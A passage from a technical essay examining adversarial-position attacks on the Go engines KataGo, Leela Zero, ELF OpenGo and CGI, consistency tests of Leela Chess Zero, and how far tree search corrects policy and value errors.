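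Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo differ in size as well as strength. According to KataGo's developer, Wu, Leela Zero's final network has 40 residual blocks, twice as many as ELF OpenGo's. Wu also says Leela Zero trained partly on games generated by ELF OpenGo networks, so the two engines are not independent cases.

KataGo's third place for value robustness is less likely to be chance than the order of the weaker policy heads. One stone misled its value head in 99% of games, against 90% for Leela Zero and 92% for ELF OpenGo. The two engines with the least robust value heads, KataGo and CGI, are also the two whose networks predict more than a single value, which may be the reason. CGI's network has 31 value outputs, one for each komi from −7.5 to 22.5, and KataGo's predicts the final score and the owner of each intersection. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo follow AlphaGo Zero's design with a single value.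 With only four engines this may be a coincidence, and nobody seems to have tested the explanation.

Underweighting the value during training is a less likely cause, at least for CGI. Wu and colleagues weighted each of the 31 value outputs at 0.2 in the loss, for a total of 6.2, compared with 1 for the policy.

Leela Zero's value head ranks first, but it isn't robust in absolute terms. The attack still succeeded in 98% of its games, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Leela Zero also loses to an opponent trained against KataGo.

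### Does a KataGo examiner favour KataGo?

Since the examiner is KataGo, it probably shares more mistakes with KataGo's raw network than with the other engines. The attack is then more likely to miss KataGo's errors and to count another engine's correct output as an error. Both effects make KataGo look more robust relative to the other engines than it is.

This bias can't explain KataGo's poor value result, since it favors KataGo, which still came third. The policy result needs more caution, because the bias could account for some of KataGo's lead. The examiner uses KataGo's policy to decide where to search, so a good move that the raw network overlooks may also receive few of the examiner's 800 visits. The hint described earlier reduces this problem. Using a different engine as the examiner would show how much of KataGo's lead remains, but Lan and colleagues used only KataGo.

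They also removed every position in which the value from KataGo's raw network differed from the examiner's by more than 0.1. This could favour KataGo, because its value head evaluates the remaining positions accurately. However, the value attack skips any position where the target's initial error exceeds 0.15, which should rarely happen with KataGo after the filter but can still happen with the other engines. KataGo may therefore have faced more altered positions per game, which gives the attack more chances. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

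Exact solutions to some Go endgames show that the examiner can be wrong even when a game is nearly finished. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the engine on puzzles that White wins by half a point with perfect play. Their solver splits the board into independent areas, analyses each one exactly and combines the results. In one puzzle the only winning move is K1. KataGo searched for more than 200,000 visits, and its estimated win rate for every move, including K1, stayed below 40%. Few real games are this close, so the puzzles don't indicate how often the examiner misjudged the 99 games. But the attack begins at the end of each game, and an error of this kind could affect its results when the finish is close.

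### Which games are easiest to attack?

Lan and colleagues broke the results down by source only for η<sub>adv</sub> = 0.7, averaging over the four engines. They added a sixth source, amateur games from the online platform Fox, to test whether games that people understand more easily are harder to attack. The amateur games were no harder to attack. Two-stone attacks on the value succeeded in 94% of them and attacks on the policy in 87%, both within the range of the other sources.

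AlphaGo Master's games against human champions were the hardest to attack. Two-stone attacks fooled the value in 81% of these games and the policy in 80%. For the other sources, the rates were 89% to 95% for the value and 82% to 96% for the policy. One-stone attacks fooled the value in 60% of the AlphaGo Master games and in at least 78% of the games from each of the other sources.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the difference in strength between the players is responsible. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its games against human champions. In a one-sided game, the winner is soon obvious, so the value head can predict it easily. It also takes a much worse move from the policy head to lose such a game.

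To test this explanation, they generated games between two KataGo networks. The stronger, with 40 blocks, always had 800 visits per move. The weaker, with 20 blocks, had 5, 25, 100, 400 or 1,600, with 20 games at each setting. They then attacked KataGo's raw network on these games, again at 0.7. When the weaker player had only 5 visits, both outputs were hard to mislead, and the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. All the attacks succeeded more often as the weaker player received more visits.

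This supports the explanation, but more visits also improve the weaker player's moves, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gap between the players from the effect of the quality of play. The amateurs are much weaker than professionals, yet their games were about as easy to attack as the rest, which suggests that weak play alone doesn't protect an engine.

The self-play games don't fit the explanation so well. Both sides are AlphaGo Zero and therefore equally strong, but two-stone policy attacks succeeded in only 82% of these games, almost as low as for AlphaGo Master against humans. The reason may be that the attack had fewer positions to try, since by the formula above a smaller *n* lowers the success rate even if *p* stays the same. The attack used an average of 33,314 attempts over all cases. Even if the 18% of cases that failed had accounted for all the attempts, they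 would have averaged only about 185,000 each, far below the 600,000 positions that the average game offers. Part of the shortfall is normal, because the policy attack skips positions in which the player to move is behind.

KataGo's lead in policy robustness also depends on which games are tested. In the Asian TV Cup finals, one-stone attacks misled its policy in 50% of games, compared with an average of 75% for all four engines. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, KataGo did worse than average, at 68% compared with 57%. In the games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, it was close to average, at 85% compared with 84%. The results at η<sub>adv</sub> = 0.5 also suggest that self-play games are difficult for KataGo, since one stone misled its policy in 84% of them, compared with 70% of games from all five sources.

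KataGo's advantage seems largest in the LG Cup, at 45% against an average of 84%, but these numbers are doubtful. Lan and colleagues report 295,151 attempts per game for KataGo and an average of 52,055 for all four engines. That average implies a total of 208,220, which is less than KataGo's count, so the two figures can't describe the same runs. Without the LG Cup, KataGo's advantage over the average engine at 0.7 rests on games from two sources, both with human players. Each source has only 19 or 20 games, and a sample with more games between engines might have shown a smaller lead or none.

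### Later networks

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-engine comparison on newer networks, so its figures describe networks from 2022. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a newer design, which adds transformer layers to a convolutional network, but only against the opponent that uses the cyclic attack. That opponent plays whole games instead of altering single positions.

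Husna and Müller tested the policy of a later, 18-block KataGo network without search. It chose a correct move in 58% of 22 difficult endgame puzzles and in 94% of 126 positions that arise when both sides play such puzzles perfectly. A much weaker 6-block KataGo network scored 40% and 78%. The stronger network has the more accurate policy in ordinary endgames, but nobody had chosen these positions to mislead it.

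One of their comparisons comes closer to a robustness test. It uses a second version of the 22 puzzles, which keeps the value of every local fight but changes the surrounding stones so that the fights are clearly separate. The 18-block network solved an average of 12.8 puzzles in the original version and 13.6 in the modified one. The change made little difference to the total, but the network could still have solved some puzzles in one version and missed them in the other.

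## How far does the success rate depend on the thresholds chosen?

The comparison of the four Go engines mostly used a win-rate error of 0.5 as the cutoff for failure. A stricter cutoff lowers the success rates by amounts that differ between engines and between the value and policy heads.

### What each threshold lets through

Lan and colleagues published results for three values of the error threshold η<sub>adv</sub>, but for only one value of each of the other two thresholds, η<sub>eq</sub> = 0.1 and η<sub>correct</sub> = 0.15. The definitions show whether changing either of those two would raise or lower the number of successes, but not by how much.

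A higher η<sub>eq</sub> gives the attack more candidate positions, because more stones count as meaningless and more altered boards count as equivalent. In the two-stone attack, 50% more points for each colour means 2.25 times as many combinations. But the extra successes would be weaker evidence of engine error. At η<sub>eq</sub> = 0.3, a stone that raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 80% would count as meaningless, and an engine that changed its move in response might be right to do so.

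A higher η<sub>correct</sub> admits positions that the target already misjudges, where the added stones have less left to do. Together, the three thresholds fix the smallest change in the target's own estimate that can count as a successful value attack:

$$|v(s')-v(s)|\ge\eta_{\text{adv}}-\eta_{\text{eq}}-\eta_{\text{correct}}$$

With η<sub>adv</sub> at 0.5, the target's estimate must change by at least 0.25 for an attack to succeed. Suppose the examiner gives the original position 0.80 and the altered one 0.90, while the target gives 0.65 and 0.40. The attack succeeds even though the target's estimate falls by only 0.25. If η<sub>correct</sub> were 0.4, an attack could succeed without changing the target's estimate at all. Raising η<sub>adv</sub> to 0.7 or 0.9 raises the minimum change to 0.45 or 0.65, which leaves much less room for borderline cases.

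Raising η<sub>adv</sub> can only remove successes, since every error of at least 0.7 is also at least 0.5. Part of the drop in the success rate comes from positions that can't produce a large enough error. An error of 0.7 is impossible where the examiner's win rate lies between 30% and 70%, and an error of 0.9 is impossible between 10% and 90%. A stricter threshold therefore also restricts the test to more one-sided positions.

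The same η<sub>adv</sub> is harder to meet in the policy attack than in the value attack because the policy attack has extra conditions. When η<sub>adv</sub> is 0.5, the new move must be at least 40 percentage points worse than the old one on the altered board. The attack also skips positions in which the player to move is behind, so only about every other position qualifies once one side is clearly winning.

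### Raising the error threshold to 0.7 and 0.9

At η<sub>adv</sub> = 0.7, the attacks on the raw networks gave these results over the same 99 games:

| Engine | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Positions tried | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones | Positions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 86% | 94% | 44,638 | 55% | 82% | 231,895 |
| Leela Zero | 70% | 84% | 96,134 | 75% | 93% | 36,438 |
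| ELF OpenGo | 65% | 87% | 42,503 | 77% | 88% | 31,258 |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 45 | 75% | 89% | 24,915 |

Compared with the results at 0.5, the one-stone success rate against the policy fell by 12 to 17 percentage points in every engine. Against the value, the drop ranged from zero in CGI to 27 points in ELF OpenGo.

One possible reason is that the examiner measures how bad a move is in the same way for every engine, whereas the size of a value error also depends on how extreme the target's own outputs are. If the examiner puts a position at 98%, an engine whose estimate drops to 45% has failed at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, while one whose estimate drops to 5% has failed at both. A higher threshold would therefore make little difference to CGI if its value head tends to give extreme values when it is wrong. This is consistent with the attack needing only 45 attempts per game instead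 of 40. The distribution of error sizes would show whether this explanation is right, but Lan and colleagues don't report it.

The most extreme threshold, 0.9, was tested only on KataGo. Two-stone attacks still succeeded against the value in 62% of games and against the policy in 48%. A value error this large means that the target and the examiner are each at least 90% sure of opposite winners. A policy error this large means that the target's move takes it from a win rate of at least 90% to one of at most 10%. In an amateur game from the Fox platform, even a single added stone changed a target's win-rate estimate by more than 90 percentage points.

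So the existence of severe errors in KataGo's raw network doesn't depend on a lenient threshold. Comparisons between heads and engines are more fragile.

### The order of the two heads can change

Lan and colleagues state that the policy is generally harder to attack than the value. This holds for KataGo and CGI at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.7, but not for Leela Zero at 0.7, where two-stone attacks succeeded against the policy in 93% of games and against the value in 84%. At 0.5, Leela Zero's rates were almost equal, at 97% for the policy and 98% for the value, but attacks on the policy took fewer attempts.

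ELF OpenGo is the only engine for which the threshold changes whether the policy or the value is easier to fool. At a threshold of 0.5, fooling its policy took about one and a half times as many attempts as fooling its value, but at 0.7 it took about a quarter fewer. One-stone attacks succeeded about equally often against both outputs at 0.5, but at 0.7 they succeeded 77% of the time against the policy and 65% against the value.

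These gaps are 9 games out of 99 for Leela Zero and 12 out of 99 for ELF OpenGo, so chance could account for some of them. But they are enough to contradict the general statement. Averaged over the four engines at a threshold of 0.7, two-stone attacks succeeded against the value in 91% of games and against the policy in 88%. Without CGI, where attacks on the value succeeded in every game, both averages are 88%.

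The ranking of engines also depends on the measure. For value robustness at a threshold of 0.7, Lan and colleagues' order (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, KataGo, CGI) matches the two-stone success rates. ELF OpenGo would come first by one-stone success rates, and KataGo would narrowly pass ELF OpenGo by number of attempts. Lan and colleagues place Leela Zero second for policy robustness, which its attempt count supports, but its two-stone success rate of 93% is the worst of the four. KataGo ranks first for policy robustness on every measure.

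### Allowing stones outside settled territory

The limit on where the attacker may add stones is a cutoff too. Lan and colleagues' test without the territory restriction covered KataGo's raw network and four of the five sources, with η<sub>adv</sub> = 0.7. Each cell gives the success rate with the restriction and then without it:

| Games | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones |
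|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero self-play | 84% → 89% | 95% → 95% | 68% → 80% | 89% → 100% |
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master | 85% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 85% → 95% | 100% → 100% |
| LG Cup | 90% → 95% | 95% → 95% | 45% → 60% | 80% → 100% |
| Asian TV Cup | 95% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 50% → 75% | 85% → 100% |

The success rate against the value output barely changed. One-stone attacks gained about one game per source, and two-stone attacks gained none, mostly because they had almost no room to improve. The success rate against the policy output rose much more, by 10 to 25 percentage points with one stone. With two stones, attacks on the policy succeeded in every game, while attacks on the value still failed in one self-play game and one LG Cup game. KataGo shows the clearest policy advantage of any engine except CGI, but in the two-stone test that advantage depends on where the attacker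 may put the stones.

The extra successes are harder to interpret. A stone in an open area is more likely to affect a nearby fight, which would distract the policy but might also change the position's real value. In the policy attack on the Asian TV Cup games, the examiner had to evaluate about six times as many positions without the restriction (5,300 per game instead of 870), while the target evaluated only 37% more. This fits Lan and colleagues' suggestion that such stones more often change the real value. The successes still had to pass the 0.1 limit on η<sub>eq</sub>.

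### One failure among 600,000 candidates

Each of these percentages is the share of games in which at least one of about 600,000 candidates worked. If the candidates are independent, a success rate of 95% requires only five in a million to work.

If the same calculation is run backwards, KataGo's per-game two-stone policy results of 92%, 82% and 48% at the three thresholds would correspond to about 4.2, 2.9 and 1.1 failures per million candidates. As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate falls by roughly half, but the implied failure rate falls by almost three quarters.

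The published numbers show that the candidates aren't independent, though. In the value attack on KataGo at 0.7, the target evaluated 44,638 positions per game for 0.94 successes, or about 21 successes per million positions. At that rate, a game with 600,000 independent candidates would contain 12 or 13 successes on average, and the attack would almost never fail, but it failed in 6% of games. Some of those games may have had unusually few candidates, but successes probably also cluster. If a black stone at one point misleads the network, it will often do so whichever white stone accompanies it, and the same pair may work on several consecutive boards of the same game.

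The implied rates are therefore only rough. A direct estimate would require sampling altered positions at random and counting the failures, but the attack works backwards from the end of the game and stops at its first success.

The two kinds of rate can differ widely even without an attacker. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* that an AlphaZero-style Connect Four program matched a perfect solver on 78.5% of moves but completed none of 60 games without a mistake.

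### Counting failures per position in chess

The consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues ran on Leela Chess Zero count failures per position. The evaluations come from a search with 400 visits, so they are not raw outputs of the value head. Besides the rules for forced moves and for rotated or reflected boards, which came up earlier, the team applied two more:

- **Position mirroring.** Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move should change nothing. This works for any position.
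- **Recommended moves.** Playing the engine's own preferred move should leave the evaluation about the same, because the evaluation is supposed to assume best play.

Fluri and colleagues tested board transformations on positions where each side has the same four pieces, and they recorded the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections. They tested the other rules on middlegame positions from master-level games.

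Leela Chess Zero's scale runs from −1 to 1, so a difference on it is twice as large as the same difference on a scale from 0 to 1. After halving, the result is an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win. The engine also estimates the probability *d* of a draw, and with an evaluation *q* the probability of winning is (*q* + 1 − *d*)/2. The table gives the share of positions whose evaluations differ by more than each cutoff, with the cutoff in percentage points of expected score in brackets:

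| Rule | > 0.05 (2.5) | > 0.1 (5) | > 0.25 (12.5) | > 0.5 (25) | > 0.75 (37.5) | > 1.0 (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

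Leela Chess Zero's inconsistency rate varies by a factor of more than 2,000 with the threshold, from one in five transformed boards at the loosest to fewer than one in 10,000 at the strictest. KataGo's value result in Go fell only from 100% of games to 62% over what looks like a comparable tightening. The Go figures seem stable mainly because each game offers 600,000 chances of success, which hides most of the change.

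The results differ between rules partly because of how the tests are set up. Board transformations have seven chances to produce a large difference, and they are tested on artificial positions. Mirroring produces few failures, probably because AlphaZero-style networks receive the pieces sorted into the current player's and the opponent's, so a mirrored position gives the network almost the same input.

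Rare failures can still be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela Chess Zero recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

None of the four rules measures whether the engine's preferred move stays the same. In a forum post about the study, Fluri and colleagues reject such a test, partly because a position can have several equally good moves and partly because two very different evaluations can lead to the same move.

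### Searching for failures, and searching longer

The engine handles most randomly sampled positions well, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which scores each board by how much the engine's evaluation changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random boards, selects high-scoring ones, exchanges pieces between pairs and makes small random changes, such as moving a piece to an empty square. It restarts with new boards after at most 20 generations and stops once it has analysed 50,000 positions.

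The algorithm's ninefold advantage over random sampling at 1,600 visits depends on the cutoff, because the algorithm found fewer of the small discrepancies above 0.05 than random sampling did. But one of its two runs found a difference larger than 1, which random sampling never did. The forum post reports a larger advantage for strong failures, 0.4% of positions compared with 0.01%, so the size of the advantage isn't well established.

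More search reduced the failures, but slowly. For recommended moves, increasing search from 400 to 3,200 visits cut the share above the 0.05 cutoff from 19.5% to 6.5% and the share above the 0.25 cutoff from 0.2% to 0.03%. Across all cutoffs, between a seventh and a third of the failures remained after this eightfold increase. Fluri and colleagues summarise the trend as failures halving with every fourfold increase in search, which fits the smallest cutoff but understates the improvement at the larger ones.

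With a single visit, which is effectively no search, 3.2% of positions exceeded a threshold of 0.5 and 0.5% exceeded a threshold of 1. This is the chess result closest to Lan and colleagues' tests of raw networks. It still doesn't separate policy errors from value errors, because a drop after the recommended move may mean that the move was a blunder or that the value estimate was wrong for one of the two positions.

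In the comments on the post, a chess player objected that an engine with so few visits may not be superhuman, which would make its errors less surprising. The team replied with rating estimates of about 3,000 at 100 visits and 3,300 at 1,000, and the player then agreed that hundreds of visits are almost certainly enough for superhuman play.

### When the same cutoff means different things

Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish, a chess engine with a different kind of search. With its neural-network evaluation and enough search to match Leela Chess Zero's strength, its evaluations of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of cases, compared with fewer than 0.01% for Leela Chess Zero. Part of the gap comes from how the two engines scale their evaluations. Stockfish reports a certain win once its confidence is high enough, whereas Leela Chess Zero does so only when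 it has found a forced checkmate. Stockfish's evaluations are therefore more extreme, which makes the differences between them larger. The same problem could affect the comparison of value heads in Go, where one η<sub>adv</sub> applies to four engines whose win rates may not be equally extreme.

The choice of positions matters as much as the cutoff. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many such inconsistencies in Stockfish. In one test, 30.93% of positions failed with a relative tolerance of 5% and an absolute tolerance of 0.1 pawns, but only 10.48% failed with tolerances of 50% and 1 pawn. The earlier study had included random positions and searched only 10 single moves ahead. Stockfish was much more consistent with positions from real games and deeper search.

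Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies between evaluations of equivalent positions to the order in which Stockfish examines moves, which they call a feature of its search, not a bug. This explanation doesn't make both evaluations correct, but it weakens the case for treating every small discrepancy as a fault that developers should fix.

### Comparing the chess and Go rates

Lan and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 1.0 on Leela Chess Zero's scale. But they compare the target with an examiner, while the chess study compares an engine with itself. The smallest change they accept in the target's own estimate is 0.25, or 0.5 on the chess scale. At either cutoff, fewer than one in 1,000 chess positions failed with 400 visits, while almost every Go game contained a failure.

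These results don't conflict. Suppose an engine fails on 0.01% of positions, independently. In a chess game with 80 positions, it would fail at least once in about 0.8% of games. If an attacker could choose among 600,000 altered versions of those positions, the same failure rate would give an expected 60 failures per game, and practically every game would contain at least one.

Even after multiplying out the candidates, the two studies aren't equivalent, because the Go attacks in this comparison target raw networks, while the chess evaluations come after search.

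## Does tree search correct errors in the two outputs?

The Go success rates given so far are for raw networks. When Lan and colleagues let KataGo search before evaluating a position or choosing a move, their attack succeeded less often, but with two added stones it still succeeded in more than half of the games at 50 visits.

### KataGo with 1 to 50 visits

Attacking a searching engine is slow, so this test covers only KataGo and the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, with η<sub>adv</sub> at 0.5. One visit is the same as using the raw network. With more visits, the value attack targets the searched win rate and the policy attack targets the move that the search selects. The paper reports success rates without confidence intervals. The brackets here give exact 95% intervals for 19 games:

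| Visits | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (82–100) | 100% (82–100) | 84% (60–97) | 100% (82–100) |
| 5 | 89% (67–99) | 95% (74–100) | 100% (82–100) | 100% (82–100) |
| 10 | 89% (67–99) | 95% (74–100) | 95% (74–100) | 100% (82–100) |
| 25 | 84% (60–97) | 89% (67–99) | 79% (54–94) | 100% (82–100) |
| 50 | 53% (29–76) | 58% (34–80) | 21% (6–46) | 68% (43–87) |

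The intervals are wide, but the overall decline is probably not due to chance. Two-stone value attacks succeeded in all 19 games against the raw network and in 11 when the search used 50 visits. If search made no difference, the probability that all eight changed games would change in the same direction is less than 1%. For the policy, six games changed, and the same probability is 3%.

The value attack also tried more altered positions per game, averaging 76,426 at 50 visits compared with 1,016 against the raw network. Computation rose even faster, because the examiner had to evaluate 42,974 positions per game instead of 41, at 800 visits each. The total was about 38 million network evaluations per game, compared with 34,000 for the raw network.

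According to the abstract, two added stones make KataGo play a losing move at 50 visits in 58% of the games. That figure should be 68%, or 13 games out of 19. In the results, 58% is the success rate of the value attack, and 68% is the rate of the policy attack, which tests moves. Lan and colleagues' published version has the same mismatch between the abstract on the conference site and the table in the paper. The abstract's figure probably comes from the introduction, which gives success rates of "over 58%" against search without naming an attack. The two rates differ by only two games, so they don't show which output benefits more from search.

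The decline between 1 and 50 visits may also overstate how much search corrects errors, because the examiner is itself a KataGo search. Giving the target more visits makes the two more alike, and the attack can't detect mistakes they share. The hint from the original position lets the examiner avoid only some of these mistakes.

Lan and colleagues defend the small visit counts by saying that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, was already superhuman at Go with 50 visits. But AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 in self-play, and the attacks' success rates were still falling steeply when the test stopped. One-stone policy attacks succeeded 15 times at 25 visits and 4 times at 50. The data don't show where the rates would level off.

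### Can a little search make the move worse?

Lan and colleagues conclude that KataGo's move choice is less robust with a small search than with none. They found that the one-stone policy attack succeeded in 84% of games against the raw network, 100% at 5 visits, and 95% at 10 visits.

The increase from 84% to 100% comes from three games. If 5 visits made no difference, three changed games would all change in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. With two stones, the attack already succeeded in every game against the raw network, so its success rate could not increase.

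The policy attack needed an average of 18,347 attempts per game against the raw network and 3,309 at 5 visits. These counts may not be stronger support, because the same three games could account for the whole difference. In those three, the attack had to go on to two stones, which gave it far more candidates to try. If the other 16 games took as many attempts as the average game at 5 visits, the three would need about 99,000 each to produce the higher average.

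The claim is still plausible, because a very small search relies on a handful of value estimates. If the value head scores the position after the correct move too low, the search spends its remaining visits on other moves and the engine rejects a move that its policy favored correctly. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) gives examples from its comparison of Leela Chess Zero with endgame tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces. In one position, the king move Kb5 wins and Kd6 only draws. The policy gives the winning move a slightly higher probability (0.0728 to 0.0702), but the value head scores the position after the drawing move slightly higher (0.2834 to 0.2707). A small search therefore switches to the draw. A larger search switches back to the win, because the value head evaluates later positions more accurately.

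### How a low prior hides a good move

A wrong prior does its damage by delaying the first visit to a move. Suppose the policy head gives a losing move a prior of 0.9 and the only winning move a prior of 0.005. The search has tried the losing move many times and found an average value of 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. The winning move, still unvisited, has a starting value of 0.25, close to the 0.26 that KataGo's rule would give here. (KataGo applies its rule to a utility that isn't exactly a win rate, so this is an illustration and not a simulation of KataGo.)

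Take the PUCT formula with an exploration constant of 1.1, and assume that all *n* visits so far went to the losing move. The two scores are

$$0.45+1.1\times0.9\times\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n}\quad\text{and}\quad0.25+1.1\times0.005\times\sqrt{n}$$

After 100 visits they are 0.548 and 0.305. After 1,000 they are 0.481 and 0.424. The winning move takes the lead when

$$0.0055\sqrt{n}-\frac{0.99\sqrt{n}}{1+n}>0.2$$

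which first happens at *n* = 1,663. A search with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 visits would stop just before trying the only move that wins. The examiner's 800 visits wouldn't be enough either, which is why the hint from the original position matters. With only 50 visits and the other numbers unchanged, a move needs a prior of about 4% to receive even one visit. A low prior of this kind hid the capture at E1 in Lan and colleagues' opening example.

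The delay grows quickly as the prior falls, reaching about 6,000 visits at a prior of 0.25%. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older 40-block network gave the correct move a prior of 0.11%, 0.03% or 0.008%. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the search would first try these moves after about 29,000, 370,000 and 5.2 million visits, respectively.

Since June 2021, KataGo has scaled its exploration constant with the spread of the values the search has found, instead of keeping it fixed, so it explores more widely where they vary a lot. That made the engine stronger, but it can also delay the search in reaching a hidden move. If the favoured move steadily returns 0.45, the constant shrinks, and halving it would raise the delay in the example from about 1,660 to 5,600 visits.

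The starting value given to an unvisited move matters as much as the prior. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) explains that if this value is too high, the search tries every move before looking deeper, and if it is too low, the search takes a very long time to try alternatives to the best move. ELF OpenGo uses the best average found so far. In the example this is 0.45, and the winning move gets its first visit after about 180 visits instead of 1,660. AlphaGo Zero uses a fixed starting value of 0, which corresponds to a win rate of 0.5. The winning move then gets its first visit after only about 90 visits if the favoured move is at 0.45, but after about 3,300 if the value head puts the favoured move at 0.80. An inflated value can thus keep a good alternative out of the search even if the alternative's prior hasn't changed.

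One visit may also not be enough. Suppose the value head misjudges the position after the winning move and returns 0.10. The search then waits until about 17,000 visits before trying the move again. Wu noticed this problem in self-play, where random noise would draw the search to a good move and a bad first evaluation would then stop it from looking further. KataGo's training searches therefore guarantee every root move that has had a visit at least

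$$\sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

visits, where *P* is the prior after noise and *N* is the total number of visits. For a prior of 0.005 and 1,663 visits, the guarantee is four.

### When the searched value and the move fail separately

Now suppose that the first visit to the winning move goes well and returns 0.97, and that later visits confirm this. From then on, practically every visit goes to the winning move. But the engine plays the most visited move, and the losing move has a lead of 1,663 visits:

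| Total visits | Searched value | Move played | Error in the value | Loss from the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.45 | losing | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2,500 | 0.62 | losing | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 3,400 | 0.72 | winning | 0.25 | 0 |

At 2,500 visits, the engine correctly predicts that it will win but still plays the losing move. With η<sub>adv</sub> at 0.5, a policy attack would succeed on this position and a value attack would fail. The value error drops below 0.5 within about 70 visits of the discovery, while the move stays wrong until the search reaches about 3,330 total visits.

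In this example the value head correctly evaluates the position after each move, giving 0.45 after the losing move and 0.97 after the winning move. The searched value is wrong at 1,600 visits only because the prior kept the search away from the winning move. A successful value attack on a searching engine therefore doesn't prove that the value head is at fault, although a successful value attack on a raw network does.

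Between 1,663 and 3,330 visits, the search ranks the winning move second. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) identifies overlooked second-ranked moves as a weakness of AlphaZero's self-play and proposes generating extra training games from them.

The opposite failure, a correct move with a wrong value, happens when the value head misjudges every position by the same amount. Suppose it wrongly treats a large dead group as alive, and no available move affects the group. Every move then looks 0.3 better than it is. Adding 0.3 to every move's PUCT score doesn't change which move scores highest, as long as the starting value for unvisited moves shifts too, as it does in KataGo. The engine chooses the same move it would have chosen without the error, but reports a win rate 30 percentage points too high.

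### Value errors that survive averaging

Search improves value estimates by averaging many of them, which helps only with errors that differ between positions. Write the network's value for the *i*th position below a move as the true value *V*<sub>*i*</sub> plus a shared error *b* and an individual error ε<sub>*i*</sub>. The average over *N* positions is

$$Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i+b+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i$$

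If the individual errors are independent and typically 0.2 in size, their average shrinks to about 0.01 after 400 visits, but averaging does not reduce an error of 0.3 that is common to all the evaluations.

A stone added to the board stays in every later position of the search tree unless it is captured, so if it misleads the value head at the root, it may do so throughout the tree. The added stones remain in the move history only briefly, because KataGo's network receives just the last five moves. After five more moves in the tree, errors that depend on the history should therefore disappear from the value estimates. They remain in the root's priors, because the network computes those from the root position with the misleading history still in place. This may partly explain why move errors survive 50 visits, but Lan and colleagues didn't test it.

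KataGo's developers noticed that the network repeated value errors in ordinary play. It may judge the same tactic promising in many branches, and the search then has to explore each one to find that the tactic fails. In late 2020 they added a correction that learns from the first few failures. It groups positions by the locations of the last two moves, the 5-by-5 pattern around the last move and a few other details. For each group, it measures how far the network's first estimate differs from the average of the estimates deeper in the search, and subtracts 35% of the typical difference from the network's estimates in that group. If the network typically overrates a tactic by 0.2, the correction lowers the next estimate of that tactic by 0.07.

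KataGo's subtree value bias correction makes the engine 30 to 60 Elo points stronger. It compares shallow estimates with deeper ones from the same network, so it can't remove an error that both share. If both are 0.3 too high, for example, the difference between them is zero and the correction changes nothing.

### How much search repairs in solved chess endgames

Tablebases contain the true result of every position they cover, so researchers can check an engine's moves without an examiner. Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on all 20.7 million distinct three- and four-piece endgame positions in which the choice of move can change the result. They counted a mistake whenever the engine's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

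The strong network's policy alone made 47,586 mistakes, about one in 435 positions. Search with 400 visits per move removed 98.5% of them, leaving 714, or one in 29,000 positions. With a much weaker network, search removed 92%, reducing mistakes from about 2.06 million to 172,000. The weaker network's value head and policy head are both worse, so the comparison doesn't show which of them limits how many mistakes search can correct.

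In queen-versus-rook endgames, search corrected every policy mistake when the checkmate that separates right moves from wrong ones was only a few moves away, but it left some mistakes uncorrected when that checkmate was further off. This is consistent with search working by reaching positions whose result is certain, where the value head's estimate no longer matters.

Three more positions from the study show how the outcome depends on the value head:

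| Policy prefers | Value head prefers | What search does |
|---|---|---|
| a draw (0.107 against 0.097) | the win (0.348 against 0.007) | finds the win after a few visits |
| the win (0.356 against 0.348) | a draw (0.146 against 0.105) | plays the draw at up to 1,600 visits and the win from about 2,700 |
| a draw (0.323 against 0.284) | a draw (0.914 against 0.850) | plays the draw until about 12,000 visits |

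The priors in these positions are close together, so the search visits every candidate early, and the value head's estimates determine which one it searches more. Haque and colleagues conclude that search fixes policy mistakes where the value head is accurate, but that a small search can do harm where it isn't. In the endgames they examined, a deeper search eventually found the right move every time.

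These positions are a complete set, and nobody selected them to mislead the engine. If altered Go positions behaved like chess endgames, even an error rate of one in 29,000 would give an attacker about 20 mistakes among 600,000 candidates.

### When deeper search makes things worse

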